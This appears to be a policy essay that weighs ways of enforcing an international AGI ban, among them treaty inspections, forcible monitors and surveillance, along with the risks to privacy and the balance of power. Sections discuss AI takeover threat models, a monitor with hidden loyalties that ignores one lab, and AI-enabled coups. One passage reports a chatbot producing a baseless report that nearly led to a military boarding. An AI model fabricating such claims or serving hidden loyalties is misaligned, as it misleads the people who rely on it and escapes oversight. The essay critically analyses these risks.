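The draft by Scher and colleagues sets numerical limits that states must not cross, and it lets a suspected state clear itself by admitting inspectors. Its penalties range from sanctions to the destruction of AI hardware, so they can both punish a violator and deny it the means to continue.

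Under what MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint", leaders would threaten to destroy unmonitored AI infrastructure even if the target considered this grounds for military retaliation.

MIRI expects the coalition would seldom have to carry out such a threat. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the US, China or both, so economic pressure and offers of access might be enough to persuade them to join. This is plausible for most of the world, but it doesn't help if the US or China cheats. Neither could appeal to a higher authority, and each could only threaten the other with economic pressure, sabotage or attack. Between these two countries, the agreement would work much like MAIM, but with clearer red lines and better information.

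#### What a failure to enforce would do

MIRI also worries about a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. One such attempt could end the agreement, because members with their own chips might leave and join the race if they discovered the attempt and weren't sure they could stop it.

MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent, but the case is less reassuring for AGI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal because a few North Korean bombs didn't make it pointless for other countries to comply. In MIRI's own view, a single superintelligence would make compliance with an AGI ban pointless.

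#### Acting on bad evidence

Even seizing chips, which sounds mild compared with bombing, can bring armed forces into contact. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of a near-clash in the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. A coalition that stopped ships to look for smuggled AI chips would run a similar risk each time.

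MIRI replies that leaders wouldn't make such threats lightly. If the existing checks left them unsure, they would first spend billions of dollars on better ones and demand more intrusive inspections. This would reduce mistakes at sites that inspectors could enter, but it wouldn't help much if a state refused inspection for unrelated military reasons and the others had to guess what it was hiding.

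International law is also an obstacle. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, which either the US or China can veto. Members of an agreement could consent to inspections and penalties for themselves, but they couldn't waive the Charter's protection for a country that had never joined. MIRI describes the use of force as existential self-defense, but many governments would reject that reading, at least until they shared MIRI's view of the danger.

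### Enforcing without any state's consent

A laboratory or government that imposed a monitor on the whole world couldn't rely on foreign courts, customs officers or trade partners. The enforcer would need military or cyber superiority over all the resisting states combined, whether a person or the AI gave the orders.

It would also have to keep that superiority. Yudkowsky's imagined AI that burns all the world's GPUs would leave the factories standing. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year had been produced that year. At that rate, the factories could replace all of it in about 18 months, and governments would have a strong motive to rebuild and to punish those responsible. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control the factories, which means controlling the countries that own them.

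Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that planning such an act also does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals of a laboratory with such a plan would race partly because they feared the laboratory might destroy the world by mistake, and perhaps to carry out their own version. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

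Critch thinks his alternative, in which many institutions each build a part, would be safer because the world would change gradually and nobody would have to fear a sudden takeover. He doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would still control the weapons meant for countries that refused monitoring, and might turn them on their own citizens. Another commenter thought the pulse emitters in Critch's example would probably need explosive warheads, so using one to disable a foreign data center would amount to firing a missile at it.

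Other critics say Critch lists the costs of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to cooperate. Governments haven't even agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and earns far less money than AI. These critics think a single actor is much more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the fear it causes. Critch's supporters answer that an AI able to defeat every army and then run the world would be about as hard to make safe as the superintelligence it was supposed to prevent.

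The critics are right that wide cooperation is hard, but a forcible monitor would also be hard to build, because the logic of MAIM applies to it too. Rivals would see a project to build an AI stronger than all the world's armed forces as a bid for dominance and sabotage it, and they would have little reason to believe a promise to use the AI only against AGI. A state could avoid this only by keeping the project secret until it was finished, while its rivals were looking for secret projects.

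### What the US and China have agreed so far

No international body has the legal power to inspect a country's AI projects without its consent, let alone stop them. Governments can act within their own jurisdictions. The US can refuse export licenses for chips. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but the company could still train the model elsewhere.

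China's commerce ministry said that the US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The two countries then agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

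Berkowitz pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. According to Huxiu, the main disagreement is over who gets to decide that something is a serious threat to national security. China wants reciprocal rules, so that the US can't set the definition alone. The US trade representative said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda, which kept Washington's strongest means of pressure out of the talks.

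*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, suggests topics for the November round of China-US talks on AI. It proposes common grades of risk, rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and penalties for failing to report. The penalties would be a small form of enforcement, though they would apply only to failures to report, not to AI development itself.

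Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two countries would use their dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Apart from the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced afterward, the meeting produced general statements. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The account mentions no inspections, limits on training or penalties.

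It isn't clear whether the dialogue took place in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The two sides also remained divided on AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest American restrictions to test the thaw in relations. Even the mildest measure in the table can therefore make it harder to negotiate an agreement that includes the others.

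Researchers who want the talks to produce results have mostly proposed modest steps. Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and describes the approach as modest and pragmatic. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with military and civilian subgroups, modeled on an existing US-China forum for preventing accidents at sea. After an incident, the two sides would use the group to consult and review what happened, which would give each a regular way to ask the other for an explanation.

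Checks on compliance would be a bigger step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over AI leaves any safety talks vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification. But Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, think the US and China could both benefit from verifying shared safety commitments (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods that both can trust.

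The authors don't speak for their governments, and they say that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Verification of this kind could give the two governments better evidence of a violation, but they would still have to negotiate what either could do about it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

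## Costs to privacy, free research and the balance of power

How much a monitor would restrict people's liberty depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous project needs. If only huge clusters are dangerous, the monitor can watch just a few hundred operators. If smaller computers become dangerous, it has to watch many more people, almost none of whom want to build AGI.

### How the monitored population grows

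The numbers of owners in the table are rough guesses.

| Smallest computer that matters | Who owns one | Number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cloud and AI companies, governments | Hundreds |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Also universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups | Thousands or tens of thousands |
| One H100 | Also small firms and some individuals | Perhaps hundreds of thousands |
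| One good gaming card | Also gamers, video editors and students | Tens of millions or more |
| Any computer | Most people | Billions |

The treaty draft would start by monitoring computers of 16 H100-equivalents or more. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a single H100 would need monitoring in about two and a half years, and a gaming card with a fifth of an H100's speed in about four. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, the gaming card would need monitoring in less than two years.

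The draft restricts research partly to prevent this. Thousands of researchers would lose some freedom so that nobody has to monitor home computers, such as those gamers use. If the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its old pace, the limit would take about 25 years to fall to one H100. But if somebody published a much more efficient training method despite the restrictions, the authority might have to monitor home computers as well as restrict research.

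### Bostrom's worn sensors

If almost any computer could be dangerous, the authority would have to watch what people did with them. The extreme version of this surveillance is Bostrom's "freedom tags", cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Encryption would offer no protection, because the cameras would record whatever the wearer typed or read. Bostrom's figure is $140 per person a year, so tags for eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces. He thinks lower crime might save more than that.

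AI would also remove the shortage of staff that limited earlier police states. Turchin points out that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, dominated the country's citizens without modern computers. But it had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, and watching the whole world at that ratio would take about 45 million. If software watched everyone instead and raised one false alarm per person per year, about 230,000 officers working eight hours a day could review every alarm, at five minutes each.

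Bostrom suggests several protections. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Operating the system could also require the agreement of several independent bodies. He leaves open how likely these protections are to work in practice. No country could safely opt out. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom argues, a state that refused surveillance for the sake of its citizens' privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists.

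He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views and make people afraid to be unusual. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, but his critics think they deserve more attention. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether security policies aimed at existential risks would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

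Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppressive surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence, but the effect could matter if surveillance worked only moderately well. A system that caught half of all would-be destroyers but doubled their number would leave as many at large as before, while one that caught 99.9 percent would have to multiply their number a thousandfold to do the same.

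Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could spot the dangerous ones before anyone invented them. This would help less with AGI, because governments already know about it and companies are openly trying to build it.

### Private conversations and AI use

Most proposals are far less intrusive than worn cameras, but some would still examine very personal material. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher suggests running classifiers on all inference, which would cover people's questions to chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Intelligence agencies might also intercept high-risk researchers' communications, talk to people close to them and look for suspicious payments.

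A classifier could scan a billion conversations without showing any to a person. The greater danger is that somebody changes what it screens for. If AI companies can easily make their classifiers screen for AI research, a government could have them screen for criticism of its leaders too, and users might never know.

A government can interpret a surveillance power very broadly. Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let investigators obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, including those of people under no suspicion. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. In 2014, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

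### Freedom to research and publish

The treaty draft's ban on some research would extend to teaching and publishing it. For research close to what the ban covers, Scher's list includes official review of plans before a project starts and of results before publication. Scher admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. Reviewers would probably block many harmless projects if they expected blame for missing a dangerous breakthrough but not for being too strict.

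Scher and colleagues cite American controls on cryptography as a precedent. The US treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its export until 1996, and officials have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography-related patents. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it without an arms export license. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the First Amendment protected such code.

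The controls also made the internet less secure. Companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

Restrictions on AI research could also delay safety work. To make AI follow human intentions, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This method also made chatbots much more useful, so a reviewer might have banned it as an advance in capability. The treaty draft's restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a long record of success, so banning too much of their work would prolong them.

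### Wrongful accusations

If an AI reviewer checked one piece of work a week from each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, and wrongly flagged one piece in a thousand, it would raise 70 false alarms a week, or about 3,600 a year. This would be tolerable if each led only to a short conversation, but much worse if researchers lost jobs or visas while waiting for officials to clear them.

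Scher and colleagues think the penalties for a conviction may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Stings also risk tempting people who would never otherwise have joined a secret project, because an undercover agent may offer them money and chips.

Investigators can also misunderstand the science. In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted laboratory device called a pocket heater. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later, after experts, including one of the device's inventors, explained that the designs in Xi's emails showed something else. An AI reviewer might have noticed the mistake, but a flawed one could make the same mistake in every laboratory it checked.

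Fear of such cases can drive researchers away. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022, after prosecutions under a Justice Department program called the China Initiative. About 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. An agreement to stop AGI would be weaker if researchers who feared false accusations moved to countries outside it.

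### Use against political opponents

Scher warns that bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression. The risk varies greatly by mechanism. Whistleblower programs are minimally invasive and hard to repurpose. Interception, searches and monitoring software on work devices would need much stronger safeguards, because a government could use them to learn just as much about a journalist or an opposition politician.

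Democracies have misused similar powers. In 1963 US Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. to look for communist influence. The FBI then bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge suicide. More recently, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. A 2022 court opinion described improper FBI searches of that data for information on Americans, including people arrested during protests and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

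A monitor with power over hardware would give a government another way to attack its opponents. A ruling party that controlled the remote off switch for chips described in the treaty draft could shut down a critic's cloud provider and claim that the provider had failed an inspection.

### Whoever controls the monitor

The FBI's abuses needed agents, technicians and officials who were willing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without many helpers. Today, *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. The report describes three dangers, and a powerful monitor could involve all of them:

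- **AI workers loyal to one leader.** AI inspectors and analysts could replace people who might have refused an improper order or told a journalist about it.
- **Secret loyalties.** A hidden instruction could make the monitor ignore one laboratory's forbidden project.
- **Exclusive access.** The monitor's controllers could see every rival's progress. If the monitor were a superhuman AI, they might also be the only people with one.

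*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever controlled a superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI program and escape political checks. A superhuman monitor's official purpose would be to stop other AI programs, so the early stages of a takeover might look like ordinary enforcement. The controllers could accuse a rival of breaking the rules, produce evidence that only their system could interpret, and then disable the rival's chips.

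Controllers could also protect their position by lawful means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by shaping regulation. The treaty draft could allow this, because chipmaking machines could move between member states only with the council's unanimous approval. The United States and China could therefore each stop another country from importing what it needed to build a chip industry. The rule is meant to prevent a country from joining, building up its factories and then leaving to make AGI, but it would also protect the two leaders from competition.

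They would also learn more than anyone else, because the technical body must share everything it collects with both of them. Foreign inspectors could have less access to sites important to national security, where more of the checks would be automated. A university might therefore have to let inspectors see more than an intelligence agency would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might consider these differences unfair.

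A regime with such a monitor could last a very long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Many past dictatorships ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's support. An AI police force wouldn't die or change sides, at least if it worked as intended, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. The risk of somebody capturing the monitor would also build up, so a risk of 1 percent a year would reach about 26 percent over 30 years.

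#### The danger of having no monitor

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments but think continuing to race is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that companies could use AI systems internally to gain intelligence-gathering and cyberwarfare abilities like those of a state, without democratic checks.

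Unrestricted AI development could also concentrate power, so power may not stay widely spread if nobody builds a monitor. This is a weaker argument for building one if the monitor is likely to fail. Suppose unrestricted development carries a 10 percent risk of lasting tyranny, and a monitor has a 50 percent chance of preventing that development for good. The monitor then lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about 5 percentage points of its own. If it failed, the owners of a new superintelligence might also inherit a working surveillance system.

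The reply is much stronger for a modest monitor than for a superhuman one. Narrow tools that count chips and compare records would give their controllers useful information, but far less power than a superintelligence would. A superhuman monitor would create the concentration of power that its defenders want to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

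### What inspections cost a state

Governments also have secrets to protect. That concern was part of the 1963 dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit suspicious sites, where they would also have a chance to spy. Daley stresses that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty both countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

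Daley expects the same conflict over AI, and argues that better monitoring could make it worse through a feedback loop:

1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Officials and politicians in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

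AI increases what a rival can learn from inspection data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, so an inspected state has to consider what its records might reveal in the future as well as now.

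Opponents of an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt about whether monitoring would catch cheating. In the debate over nuclear testing, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult, as supporters of a ban emphasized. Opponents focused on the cases in which cheating would be easiest. Politicians who disliked an AI treaty could similarly treat every imaginable hidden computing cluster as proof that nobody could enforce it.

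The fear of spying is reasonable. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

But states have sometimes found a compromise. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay outside certain former missile plants for up to 13 years, according to Scher and colleagues. They could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some, but couldn't enter the plants. This was practical because a missile is too big to hide in a small truck. The same approach would be harder for AI, since a chip running a forbidden job looks the same from outside as one running a chatbot.

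Daley also says the argument holds only if both countries want to avoid surprises. A country that expected its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to accept monitoring.

### Which safeguards would help

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing only an agreed finding | Inspectors reading private conversations and secrets | Wrong findings, and secret changes to what the software looks for |
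| Watching chips, not people | Interviews, interception and limits on publishing | Better algorithms, which make ever smaller computers dangerous |
| International warrants | Arbitrary searches | Screening of everyone who uses AI |
| Independent courts | Wrongful punishment and some political abuse | Secret programs, and countries without independent courts |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that become permanent | Routine renewal, and records that officials have already collected |

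#### Disclosing only an agreed finding

If the monitor reports only whether a job was legal, inspectors needn't see the job. Daley would go further and add "filterability", which would let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley expects filterability to slow the feedback loop without stopping it, because some information will always leak and governments will still argue over how much doubt is acceptable.

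A promise to use data for only one purpose protects privacy less than not collecting the data. Singapore's government said in 2020 that its COVID-19 contact-tracing system would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes, but people had already joined under the original promise.

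#### Watching chips, not people

An authority that tracked only large clusters would avoid most of the harm to individuals. It wouldn't need to question researchers, read papers before publication or build files on people's friends. Tracking only large clusters is the best protection for individuals while dangerous projects need a lot of hardware. Once they don't, the authority has to choose between restricting research and watching many more people's computers.

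#### International warrants

Under Scher's proposal, the host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment. Requiring warrants from that judge could stop foreign inspectors from searching wherever they liked and make it harder for local officials to protect a friend. But a government might accept only judges who were unlikely to cause it trouble. Warrants are also designed for a particular suspect or place, so they would do little to limit software that screens everyone's requests.

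#### Independent courts

Courts can compensate innocent people and strike down unlawful programs, but only if somebody can bring a case. The secret US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. These figures overstate the court's willingness to approve applications, because the government sometimes changed or withdrew them after judges raised concerns. An ordinary appeals court didn't rule against the bulk collection of phone records until 2015, nine years after the collection began and two years after Snowden exposed it.

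Courts would offer less protection in China, where they answer to the Communist Party. An international court could hear complaints from people there, but China would have to agree to obey it.

#### Expiry dates

*The 'Stomp Reflex'* (Kemp, 2021) argues that politicians tend to seek more power during crises. An expiry date on that power forces them to justify keeping it. The treaty draft sets an expiry date for the director-general's emergency changes but not for the agreement itself.

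Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept extending it, including several times while the public knew nothing about the bulk collection of phone records, and let it lapse in 2020. Legislators would find it even harder to let an AGI monitor lapse if they believed that one undetected project could kill everyone. They could require the monitor's operators to publish their false accusations and known abuses before each vote, and to delete old records even if legislators voted to renew the monitor.
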